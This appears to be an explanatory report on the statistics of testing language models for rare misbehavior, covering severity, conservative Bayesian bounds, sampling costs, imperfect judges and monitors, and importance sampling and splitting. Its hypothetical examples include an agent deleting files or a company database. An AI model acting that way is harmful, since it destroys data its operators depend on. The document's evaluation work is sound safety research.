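A likelihood ratio can be large simply because the evaluator chose an alternative with a high failure rate. After 1,000 clean trials, the likelihood ratio for "never fails" is about 23,000 against a failure rate of 1 in 100, but only 1.1 against a rate of 1 in 10,000. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, objects to treating such comparisons as strong evidence when the two hypotheses leave out other possibilities. In an example she discusses, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so favors "90% of swans are white", but does little to rule out other percentages.

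Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, asks instead how severely the data have tested a claim. A claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and if the test would very probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. For the claim that the misbehavior rate is below p1, the severity of a clean run is

1 − (1 − p1)^n

The severity for the claim that a model's failure rate is below p1 is the probability that a model with rate p1 would have failed at least once. After 1,000 clean trials, the severity is 95% for the claim that the rate is below 0.3%, which is also the 95% upper bound. It is 63% for a rate below 1 in 1,000, 10% for below 1 in 10,000 and 0.1% for below 1 in a million.

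Severity measures how well the test has probed a claim, while a posterior probability measures how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose a developer is 90% sure before the test that the rate is below 1 in a million. After 1,000 clean trials they should still be about 90% sure, but nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior, and the severity of the claim is only 0.1%.

A claim can also have high severity and a low probability. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier, 2025) reviews a dispute over a medical test that is wrong 5% of the time, both for people with the disease and for people without it. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, a randomly chosen person who tests positive has only a 1.9% chance of having it. Howson argued that error-based methods would still lead to the conclusion that the person is ill. Mayo replied that statisticians should use the disease's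 frequency in the population when it is known and the person is chosen at random. Dethier accepts this reply but thinks that such examples cannot settle whether severity or posterior probability matters more. Nobody knows how often new language models are misaligned, so the prior rests on judgment. Severity can be assessed without that judgment, but it doesn't give the developer a probability to weigh against the harm of a mistake.

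Severity also accounts for selective reporting. In the earlier example of a developer who repeats a 2,995-trial test up to ten times and reports only a clean run, the severity of "below 1 in 1,000" falls from 95% to 60%, but the likelihood ratio calculated from the reported run alone is unchanged. A Bayesian with the full record would correct the error by including the failed tests, but someone who reads only the final report can't.

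### Using the worst prior

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have developed conservative Bayesian inference, which uses prior beliefs without requiring a whole prior. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then calculates the result under the worst prior consistent with them. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) use this method to calculate how many miles self-driving cars must drive without a death to give a 95% probability that they are at least as safe as human drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The manufacturer aims to make the cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. The assessor states only a negligible minimum risk and θ, the prior probability that the cars have met this goal.

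The worst prior puts probability θ at the design goal, the highest rate that still meets it. It puts the rest just above the human rate, where the cars would be too dangerous but as likely as possible to pass the test. With only two rates to compare, the calculation is an ordinary likelihood-ratio update. The cars need 69 million miles without a death if θ is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%. The usual 95% confidence bound requires 275 million, whatever the assessor believed beforehand. For a language model with a target of 1 in 1,000 and a design goal of 1 in 100,000, the same method requires about 750 clean trials if θ is 90% and about 5,200 if it is 10%, compared with 2,995 for the confidence bound.

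Another version starts with the "probability of perfection", which is the probability that a system will never fail in its intended use. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) explain why this can be more useful than claiming a tiny failure rate. To be 99% sure of no failure in 100 uses, an assessor needs a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 per use. For 10,000 uses, the rate must be about 1 in a million. An assessor who is 99% sure that the system is perfect has the same confidence for any number of uses. A claim of perfection can also rest on different evidence, such as a design simple enough for engineers to get right. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) similarly describes how assurance work in software certification builds confidence that the software has no faults,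 and how failure-free operation then adds to that confidence.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how to find the worst prior when the assessor states only a probability P that the system is perfect. They prove that the worst case gives all the remaining probability to a single failure rate q. After n clean uses, the probability of m more is then

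[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

If q is close to 1, a few clean uses rule out the fault, and if q is close to 0, future failures are unlikely anyway. The worst value of q lies in between. For P = 50% and m = n, it is about 0.88/n, which gives the faulty system a 41% chance of passing. Even then, the probability that a clean run is followed by another of equal length is above 80%. If P is 90%, that probability is above 95%.

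### How much of the result comes from the prior?

One objection is that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior when the rates of interest are very low. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a model never misbehaves, and then records 10,000 clean trials. Under Strigini and Povyakalo's worst case, the chance of another 10,000 clean trials is at least 97%, but the guarantee for the next million is only 90.5%, barely more than the developer believed before testing. Similarly, in the car study by Zhao and colleagues, no amount of driving can support a bound lower than the manufacturer's goal, because the assessor has not stated any belief about rates below it.

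Clean trials may also do little to raise the probability of perfection. In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) consider an assessor who states the probability of perfection and the probability that the failure rate is above some small value. The worst prior puts the remaining probability on failure rates so close to zero that no test can detect a failure. If an assessor gives 90% to perfection and 5% to rates above 1 in 1,000, even an unlimited clean run can guarantee a probability of perfection of no more than 94.7%. Zhao and colleagues call this worst case too conservative to be very useful in practice. They suggest that assessors examine the priors their stated beliefs allow and discard unreasonable ones, provided they do so before seeing the test results.

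The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* gives another reply, that engineers and regulators can treat a very conservative result as a warning about claims that rest on less rigorous reasoning. The method does at least show how much confidence comes from the prior. But its result is conservative only for the claim and model used in the calculation. Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another. The result also depends on whether trials are assumed to be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if trials may be correlated and the system cannot be perfect, a longer clean run can eventually reduce confidence in a bound, because it increasingly suggests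 that every trial is repeating the same result.

Applying these methods to language models requires a defensible prior, and a prior belief in perfection is hard to defend. Unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, a model gives every possible text some probability, including texts that count as failures, so its misbehavior rate cannot be exactly zero. Strigini and Povyakalo allow for "quasi-fault-freeness", a failure rate very close to zero, but the assessor still needs evidence for it. In the car study, much of that evidence comes from simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately from the machine-learning components. A language model developer could try to make a similar case using a simple external safeguard, but that case would support a claim about the safeguarded system, not about whether the model inside it is misaligned.

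## Why can direct sampling not reach rates below one in a million?

A developer who cannot defend a strong prior has to run more trials to claim a lower misbehavior rate. No theorem sets a lowest rate that trials can support. By the rule of three, 3 million independent clean trials put a 95% upper bound of one in a million on p, and 3 billion put it at one in a billion. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that others had read their earlier work on safety-critical software as setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They had only calculated how much failure-free operation each claim requires, and left readers to judge whether that much was feasible.

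Estimating p takes more trials than bounding it, because an estimate needs failures to count. In n trials the number of failures has mean np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative error of the observed rate:

√((1 − p)/(np))

For small p, the relative error is 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires 100 expected failures, or 100 million trials if p is one in a million. The estimate will still be off by more than 10% about a third of the time. To be within 10% in 95% of tests, the evaluator needs about 384 million trials. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives a looser working figure of about a million samples for a rate of one in 100,000, which produces ten failures on average and a relative error of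 32%.

### What the trials would cost

The cost depends mainly on how long each trial is. If a developer pays $10 per million tokens, whether the model reads or writes them, a short chat trial that uses 1,000 tokens (half of them for the judge) costs one cent. A four-hour run by an agent (a model that carries out a task on a computer by itself) costs $20 if it uses 2 million tokens, including the judge's reading. These are round numbers for illustration, and the totals below rise and fall in proportion to them.

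| Goal | Trials | Cost for short chats | Cost for agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound p at 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300 | $600,000 |
| Bound p at 1 in a million | 3 million | $30,000 | $60 million |
| Estimate a p of 1 in a million to within 10% | 100 million | $1 million | $2 billion |
| Bound p at 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 million | $60 billion |

On these assumptions, a large developer can afford to test a chatbot down to one in a million, although it would cost 30 times as much as the 100,000 trials that Kaur takes as a practical limit. Getting 3 million independently drawn prompts is harder, since the largest suite in Kaur's audit has 2,100 questions. A company with many users can draw prompts from past conversations, as OpenAI's researchers do, but outside evaluators rarely have that many to draw from.

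For agents, three million runs of four hours each would take 12 million hours, or 50 days with 10,000 agents working at once. The 100 million runs needed for an estimate would take the same agents more than four and a half years. The evaluator could not shorten this by counting each action as a trial, because the actions in one run share a task and a history and are far from independent. If prices fell tenfold, the same budget would give a bound ten times lower, but for agents that bound would still be well above one in a million on most budgets.

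In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, a model that gave no harmful answer in its 3.13 million samples would have had a 95% upper bound of about one in a million on its average rate of harmful answers over the 313 queries. Differences between the queries do not weaken this bound, because each query received the same number of samples. For the wider population of harmful queries, the bound would have been about 1%, even if the 313 queries had been drawn from it at random.

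None of the models came close to a clean run. Even Olmo-3-7B answered only about 257 of the queries without a single failure. For each of those queries, 10,000 answers without a failure support a 95% confidence bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, or about 0.09% if all the bounds are to hold together with that confidence. So one of the largest published experiments of this kind can bound the failure rate at about one in a thousand on the queries where the model never failed.

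### The test has to be larger than the deployment

Whether a bound is low enough depends on how often people will use the model. After n clean trials, the expected number of failures in N similar uses could be as high as 3N/n. For a million clean trials, that upper limit is about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Liu and colleagues, citing OpenAI, put ChatGPT's traffic at more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, the limit would be 7,500 failures a day.

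To bring the expected number of failures below one, n must be larger than 3N, so the test must be more than three times the size of the deployment. For a single day of ChatGPT's traffic, this means 7.5 billion clean trials, which would cost $75 million on the assumptions above. Cheaper tokens would lower that cost, but they would probably also increase use, and therefore the number of trials required.

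### The judge's errors

A judge that catches only a share s of failures records them at the rate ps. The model then passes with probability (1 − ps)^n, and the upper bound after a clean run rises to

3/(ns)

If s is one half, a bound of one in a million takes 6 million clean trials. The evaluator must also estimate s, usually by showing the judge some known failures. If the judge catches 50 out of 50, the 95% lower bound on s is about 94%, but only for failures like those 50. A failure that occurs once in a million trials may look nothing like them. If the judge cannot detect one kind of failure, s is zero for that kind, and no number of trials will reveal those failures.

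False alarms make a clean run almost impossible, even for a model that never misbehaves. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, it will raise about 300 false alarms in 3 million trials. A model that misbehaves once in a million trials would add about three true alarms.

The evaluator can't just subtract the expected 300 false alarms, because the actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 17. Even if the judge raised exactly 300 alarms and the evaluator knew its false-alarm rate perfectly, the 95% upper bound on p would still be about one in 100,000, ten times the target. It is also hard to show that a judge is good enough to avoid this problem, because to establish that its false-alarm rate is below one in a million, the evaluator would have to run it on about 3 million outputs that people had already confirmed as harmless.

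So somebody has to review every alarm. At five minutes each, 300 reviews take 25 hours, which is manageable. But a test of 100 million trials raises 10,000 false alarms, which take over 800 hours to review, and checking the record of a four-hour agent run would take much longer than five minutes. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they dismiss one true failure in ten, s falls by a tenth. A second automated judge could reduce the workload, but an output that misleads one judge may well mislead the other, so the evaluator cannot multiply their error rates to get the chance that both are wrong.

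Littlewood and Strigini describe the same shift in conventional software. By 2011, fast and cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depended more on whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the "oracle", software testers' term for the judge.

### Aircraft software

Engineers first met this problem on a large scale when computers took over control of aircraft. The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, although it formally excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is not excessive, because 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

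In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test such a system in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example system is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, or once in 10 billion hours. With one copy under test, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and they thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten.

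Testing is difficult because the aircraft uses the software so heavily. A flight-control program that processes ten inputs a second must fail on fewer than three inputs in 10^15. If a system received only one input a month and a tester could check each input in a tenth of a second, the test would take an expected 16 days. Butler and Finelli add that systems this slow do not control aircraft, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

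Both papers examine the shortcuts engineers had hoped would help. One was to fix each fault as it appeared, fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as its programmers removed faults. According to the fitted curve, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

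Progress slows because testing finds the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, which could make the software worse by any amount. The only way they see to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. A developer who retrains a language model after each discovered failure is in a similar position. The remaining failures are ones that tests seldom produce, and the clean trials from before the retraining no longer apply to the model.

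Another shortcut was redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found many more shared failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

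Testing cannot establish whether very reliable versions fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low. A developer could make the same mistake by multiplying a model's misbehavior rate by the share of failures a monitoring program misses, because the monitor may be most likely to miss the failures the model is most likely to produce.

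### What engineers relied on instead

Since tests could not show such low rates, engineers relied mainly on evidence about how the software was made. DO-178B codified this approach for civil aircraft. In the 2011 paper's paraphrase of its position, certification requires a very low failure probability, nobody can prove in practice that a system has achieved it, and so regulators use some other method, which Littlewood and Strigini consider insufficient. (They admit that some readers called this paraphrase a caricature.) IEC 61508, another safety standard, recommends stricter development practices for more critical software. It also recommends statistical testing but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, recognizes that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

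Following good development practice is weak evidence that a system meets a numerical target for its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the assessor had no prior opinion about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next product falls short is still about 8%. In 2011 they found it discouraging that the industry had collected so little data on how well its recommended practices work.

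Others favor mathematical proof. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should design critical systems from the start with few interacting components, so that proof is feasible. Littlewood and Strigini accept that proofs can help, but point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. This objection is stronger for language models, because nobody has a formal description of what counts as a harmful conversation, and engineers do not design a trained network component by component.

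### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked through the same problem for cars. They calculated that a 95% bound requires 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. This is 32 times the distance needed for the bound. The ratio is similar for a language model, which needs 3 million trials for the bound and 100 million for the estimate, because in both cases the bound takes about three expected failures and the estimate about a hundred.

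Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers would take even more miles. If they were 20% safer, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all. If they were 5% safer, it would take 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". They recommended simulation, tests of specific scenarios, pilot studies, and regulations that change as evidence comes in, but expected some uncertainty to remain.

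Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, has since reported more than 270 million fully autonomous miles up to the end of June 2026, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. That total would support their bound only if nobody had died and the cars had not changed during those miles. Zhao and colleagues add that the manufacturer would have to redesign the car after a fatal failure, which could make the earlier data obsolete.

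Waymo's record supports much stronger conclusions about serious-injury crashes than about deaths, which are rarer. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. If crashes are independent and the rate is constant, the 95% upper bound is about one per 35 million miles, compared with one per 4.7 million for the human benchmark. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, only about three deaths would be expected over the whole distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

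Quartz (2026) puts the total up to March at over 220 million miles, so the fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, it would take more than 40 more years to reach 8.8 billion. Quartz also reports analysts' warning that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. The record therefore gives little information about other roads.

### Counting deployment as the test

The operator of a chatbot can also treat ordinary use as a series of trials. A service with 2.5 billion messages a day receives 3 million of them in under two minutes. But the operator still has to judge the outputs. If it monitors everything with a judge that wrongly flags one output in 10,000, it will get 250,000 false alarms a day, along with 2,500 true failures if p is one in a million. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take more than 2,600 people working eight hours a day. The operator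 can monitor a random sample instead, but then only the sampled conversations count as trials. They also count only while the model, its safeguards and the way people use it stay roughly the same.

The more serious limit is that failures in deployment have real consequences. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a model with misbehavior rate p, the operator has to observe 3/p uses, which would include three failures on average. This may be acceptable if the failure is a rude answer that the developer can correct. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the operator would learn that the rate was too high only from the event the test was meant to prevent. A monitor that blocks bad outputs before they take effect lets the operator count the failures it catches without harm to users, but users are exposed to the ones it misses, and the operator may never hear of them.

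A developer can limit the damage by releasing the model to a few users first, but a clean first stage says little about a much larger second one. Littlewood and Strigini give a simple formula for an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate. After a failure-free period t0, the probability that a further period t will also be free of failures is

t0/(t0 + t)

The probability is 50% if the second stage is as long as the first, and 9% if it is ten times as long. A more confident forecast would require prior knowledge or assumptions that allow extrapolation. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 2011 that the alternatives are to keep such a system out of use, deploy it with limited confidence, or set a less strict requirement for the start of its working life. They would openly treat the last option as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

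## How do importance sampling and splitting work, and can they give an upper bound?

Direct sampling is slow for rare failures because the model behaves well in nearly every trial. Two well-established statistical methods make failures more common during a test and then correct the estimate to account for this. In importance sampling, the evaluator draws trials from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, and gives each failure less weight. In splitting, the evaluator copies the runs that come closest to failure and continues from there. When they work, both methods can estimate rates far below one in a million with a reasonable amount of computation, but getting an upper bound from either is much harder.

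### Importance sampling

Let f(x) be the probability of outcome x in an ordinary trial, where x can be a prompt, an answer or both. The misbehavior rate p is the sum of f(x) over all the outcomes that the judge counts as failures. The evaluator now chooses a second distribution, g, known as the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term by g(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ f(x) = Σ g(x) × [f(x)/g(x)], with both sums over failures

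The ratio w(x) = f(x)/g(x) is the importance weight. To estimate p, the evaluator draws n outcomes from g, adds up the weights of the failures, and divides by n. A failure that is a thousand times more likely under g than under f has a weight of 1/1000. The estimate is unbiased (its average over all possible runs is exactly p) as long as every failure that can occur under f can also occur under g.

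The gain can be enormous. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives 90 or more heads with a probability of about 1.5 × 10^−17. If the evaluator instead simulates a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, 58% of the runs reach 90 heads. About 500 weighted runs then give a relative error of 10%, while direct sampling would need more than 10^18. (Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, also use this example, but their figures for it, a probability near 10^−45 and a need for 10^28 draws, are mistaken.)

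The relative error depends on the weights. If w̄ is the average weight of the failures, taken in the proportions in which they occur in ordinary trials, the variance of the estimate is (pw̄ − p²)/n, so the relative error is

√((w̄/p − 1)/n)

In direct sampling every weight is 1, and this becomes the earlier formula, √((1 − p)/(np)). The error is zero if w̄ equals p, which happens when the proposal is the original distribution restricted to failures, so that g(x) is f(x)/p for every failure and zero otherwise. Every draw is then a failure with weight p, so a single draw gives the exact answer.

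Nobody can use this ideal proposal, because calculating its weights requires knowing p. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, describe a related obstacle for language models. Let h be the probability that a partly written answer will end in failure, which equals p before the first token. To sample from the ideal proposal one token at a time, the evaluator would multiply each token's usual probability by the ratio of h after that token to h before it. Calculating h exactly means adding up the probabilities of all the failing continuations. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible sequences for a ten-token answer.

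Evaluators therefore look for a proposal that comes close to the ideal. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) gives two requirements: failures must be frequent under the proposal, and they must occur in nearly the same proportions to one another as in the original distribution. The number of draws needed depends on both. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that in many settings it is about e^D, where D is the average of ln(w/p) over failures in their original proportions. From a result in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026), it follows that

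e^D = (1/s) × e^D′

where s is the share of proposal draws that fail and D′ measures how much the proposal distorts the mix of failures. Even if half the draws fail, a badly distorted mix can make the required number of draws enormous.

### A proposal that misses a route

Suppose a model can misbehave in two ways. Route A has a probability of 1 in a million and route B 9 in a million, so p is 10 in a million. The evaluator knows only about A and builds a proposal that produces A half the time but leaves the probability of B unchanged.

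Each A failure has a weight of 0.000002, and each B failure has a weight of 1. In 1,000 draws, the evaluator sees about 500 A failures and usually no B failures. The estimate is close to 1 in a million, with an apparent relative error of only 3%. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.06 in a million, which excludes the true rate of 10 in a million.

In about 0.9% of runs, B turns up in one of the 1,000 draws. That single failure raises the estimate to roughly 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high. These rare overestimates bring the average over all runs up to exactly 10 in a million, so the estimator is unbiased even though almost every run gives a wrong estimate.

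The table shows how the true relative error with 1,000 draws depends on the proposal.

| Proposal | Weight of an A failure | Weight of a B failure | True relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1 | 1 | 1,000% |
| A at 50%, B unchanged | 2 in a million | 1 | 950% |
| A at 25%, B at 25% | 4 in a million | 36 in a million | 4.8% |
| A at 5%, B at 45% | 20 in a million | 20 in a million | 3.2% |

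Raising the probability of route A alone is hardly better than direct sampling, even though it makes half of all draws fail. Raising the probability of both routes works well, even if the evaluator gets their proportions wrong. The most important factor is coverage, the extent to which the proposal gives adequate probability to every way the failure can occur.

The standard check on the weights cannot detect poor coverage. The effective sample size is

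(Σw)² / Σw²

where both sums run over the weights of the failures that the evaluator drew. Ten failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one weight is 91 times as large as each of the other nine, the effective sample size is only 1.2, because a single draw accounts for nearly the whole estimate. A low value is a good reason to distrust the result. But a high value does not show that the estimate is right, because the formula leaves out failures that never appeared. In a typical run of the two-route example, all 500 or so failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size is about 500, the highest it could be. Yang and colleagues, who use this measure while building their proposals, accordingly describe it as a diagnostic of the stability of the observed weights.

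Chatterjee and Diaconis find the same weakness in another common check, the observed variance. They prove that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the observed variance will very probably look small enough, whatever the two distributions are. The sample size in their proof can be extremely large, but in their simulation with up to a million draws, the estimated error also stays small while the true error does not. They propose checking the largest weight as a share of the total instead, but they also give a counterexample to this check. As in the two-route case, one outcome has about half of the original probability, but the proposal hardly ever draws it.

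Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, observed such an underestimate in a simulation with two separate regions of failure. They used the cross-entropy method, which moves the proposal towards failures in stages. When the proposal had a single center, it settled on one region. The estimates were about 50% too low, yet the reported relative error was mostly below 5%. A proposal with two centers gave accurate results, but evaluators facing an unfamiliar system do not know how many centers they need.

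Incomplete coverage is sometimes harmless. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, a proposal built from only some of the most important failure points can still be efficient. In the two-route example, an evaluator who raised B and missed A would usually get 9 in a million, only 10% too low. To rely on this, the evaluator would need a reason to believe that the missing failures are the less likely ones.

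Language models make good coverage harder because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. Suppose a failing answer is 100 tokens long, and the proposal makes each token 10% less likely than the original model does. The answer's weight is then about 38,000. If it turned up once in 1,000 draws, the estimated probability of failure would be about 38, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

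### What the estimate can guarantee

An unbiased estimate that can never be negative always supports a lower bound. By Markov's inequality, such an estimate exceeds its average by a factor of 1/δ or more with a probability of at most δ. Since its average is p, the evaluator can claim with confidence 1 − δ that

p ≥ δ × estimate

At 95% confidence, p is at least one-twentieth of the estimate, however poor the coverage is. In the two-route example, the usual estimate of 1 in a million gives a lower bound of 1 in 20 million, which is correct. The bound is wrong in the 0.9% of runs where B appears.

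The evaluator can get a tighter lower bound by repeating the procedure k times independently and using the smallest estimate. The chance that all k estimates are too high by a factor of 1/c is at most c^k. With five repetitions, p is therefore at least 55% of the smallest estimate at 95% confidence. The evaluator must fix the proposal before taking the draws used in the estimate. If the search for a proposal finds no failures, the estimate will probably be zero, as Wu and Hilton warn, and the lower bound will then be useless.

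For an upper bound, the evaluator also needs a limit on the weights. Suppose that no failure has a weight above W. Then f(x) is at most W × g(x) for every failure, and adding these up shows that p is at most W times the probability of failure under the proposal. If n draws from the proposal produce no failures, the rule of three bounds that probability at 3/n with 95% confidence, so

p ≤ 3W/n

To get a bound a thousand times lower than direct sampling would give, the evaluator needs W to be 1/1,000. They must prove that the proposal makes every failure at least a thousand times likelier, including failures that nobody has thought of. (They can leave out some failures if they have another way of bounding the total probability of those.)

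This condition is strict because a proposal's probabilities add up to 1, so the outcomes that it makes a thousand times likelier can have a total probability of at most 1/1,000 in ordinary trials. A proof that all failures are among these outcomes therefore also proves, before any sampling, that p is at most 1/1,000. The clean run then multiplies that bound by 3/n.

Such a proof is possible when something outside the model restricts where failures can happen. Suppose an agent can delete files only with a tool that the software makes available in one task out of 1,000. The evaluator can limit testing to those tasks, and 3,000 clean trials would put a 95% upper bound of one in a million on the rate of harmful deletions across all tasks. Direct sampling would need 3 million trials. The thousandfold reduction comes from knowing how the software assigns permissions. There is usually no comparable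 restriction on a model that might write something harmful in reply to any prompt.

If the draws contain failures, the evaluator can still calculate an exact bound by keeping each failure with probability w/W. Each draw then has a probability of exactly p/W of producing a failure that is kept, so the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound on p/W from the number kept.

In the two-route example, half of all proposal draws go to A. If the other half keep roughly their usual mix, any other outcome is at least about half as likely to appear as in ordinary use, so its weight is at most about 2. After 1,000 draws with no failures other than A, the upper bound on all other failures is 0.6%, twice what direct sampling would give and 600 times the true rate. An evaluator can limit this loss by mixing the original distribution and a more targeted one in equal parts. No weight can then exceed 2,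 so a clean run always supports a bound of 6/n, however poorly the targeted distribution is chosen. An upper bound below 3/n requires a proof that the weights are small.

Beh and colleagues show a related result for estimates: when n draws are too few to estimate the failure rate p by direct sampling, the proposal must typically make failures more likely by a factor of more than 1/(np). For a rate of one in a million and 1,000 draws, the factor must exceed 1,000. An accurate estimate needs this increase only for typical failures, while the upper bound needs it for all of them.

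Arief and colleagues obtain an upper bound on the crash rate of a simulated car following another vehicle whose driver speeds up and brakes at random. They assume that if one set of these disturbances causes a crash, any set at least as extreme in every respect also does. Each safe run therefore shows that any set milder in every respect is safe too. They count every set not shown to be safe as a failure and use importance sampling to estimate the total probability of those sets. Apart from sampling error, this estimate is an upper bound on the crash rate. It is hard to see an equivalent for a language model, since nobody knows how to order prompts so that every prompt beyond a failing one also fails.

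Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, found a similar asymmetry when calculating how well a statistical model explains a dataset, which also requires summing over a vast number of possibilities. Importance sampling gave them lower bounds that hold with high probability. To get upper bounds, they ran the procedure in reverse from an exact sample of the target distribution, which they had only for data they had simulated. They knew of no way to get an accurate upper bound for real data. In safety testing, the exact sample would be a failure drawn at random from all of the model's failures. Direct sampling takes 1/p trials on average to produce one, so the evaluator would have to run the large number of trials that importance sampling was supposed to avoid.

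Most published results lack such guarantees. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) notes that importance sampling and splitting typically produce a single estimate or an asymptotic interval, whose stated confidence is exact only in the limit of many samples. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) says that both methods rely heavily on assumptions about the system, which are hard to justify for self-driving cars or machine-learning models.

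### Splitting

Splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more likely steps. Suppose an agent can delete a company's database only after finding a password and then logging in to the live system. It finds the password in 1% of runs, logs in 1% of the time after finding it, and deletes the database 1% of the time after logging in. The probability of all three is one in a million.

The evaluator starts 1,000 runs, and about ten of them find the password. The evaluator saves each of these at that point, makes 100 copies, and gives each copy a weight of 1/100. Because the model chooses its tokens at random, the copies continue differently. About ten of the 1,000 copies log in, and the evaluator again replaces each with 100 copies, which now have a weight of 1/10,000. About ten of these delete the database. Adding their weights and dividing by the 1,000 original runs gives

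10 × (1/10,000) / 1,000 = 1 in a million

If every copy at a given stage has the same chance of going further, the relative error is roughly 55%. Direct sampling would need about 3 million complete runs to match that, compared with 3,000 partial runs here. But in practice the copies share a history, so if the ten surviving runs are unusual, all their descendants will be too.

The method dates back to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particle transmission. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks such as image classifiers, where failure depends on a single input and there is no partial run to copy. The paper uses a score that rises as an input gets closer to causing a failure. For an image classifier, the score is the strength of the strongest wrong label minus that of the right one, so the classifier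 makes a mistake when the score reaches zero.

The evaluator first draws N inputs and sets a level that the top tenth of them reach. They discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are N inputs again. They then make many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes it below the level, and accept or reject the others by a rule that preserves the original distribution above it. This spreads the copies out, and the evaluator can set the next level. The process continues until enough inputs reach zero. The estimate is the product of the shares that passed each level:

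p = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K

where P_k is the probability of reaching level k for an input that has reached level k − 1. Six levels with a 10% share each give one in a million.

An event that is ten times rarer needs only one more level. With 10,000 inputs and independent samples at each level, the relative error would be about 7% for a rate of one in a million and 10% for one in a trillion. Webb and colleagues made 1,000 random changes to each input, which requires about 10 million evaluations of the network per level. Estimating a rate of one in a trillion would therefore take roughly 120 million evaluations, compared with about 10^14 for direct sampling.

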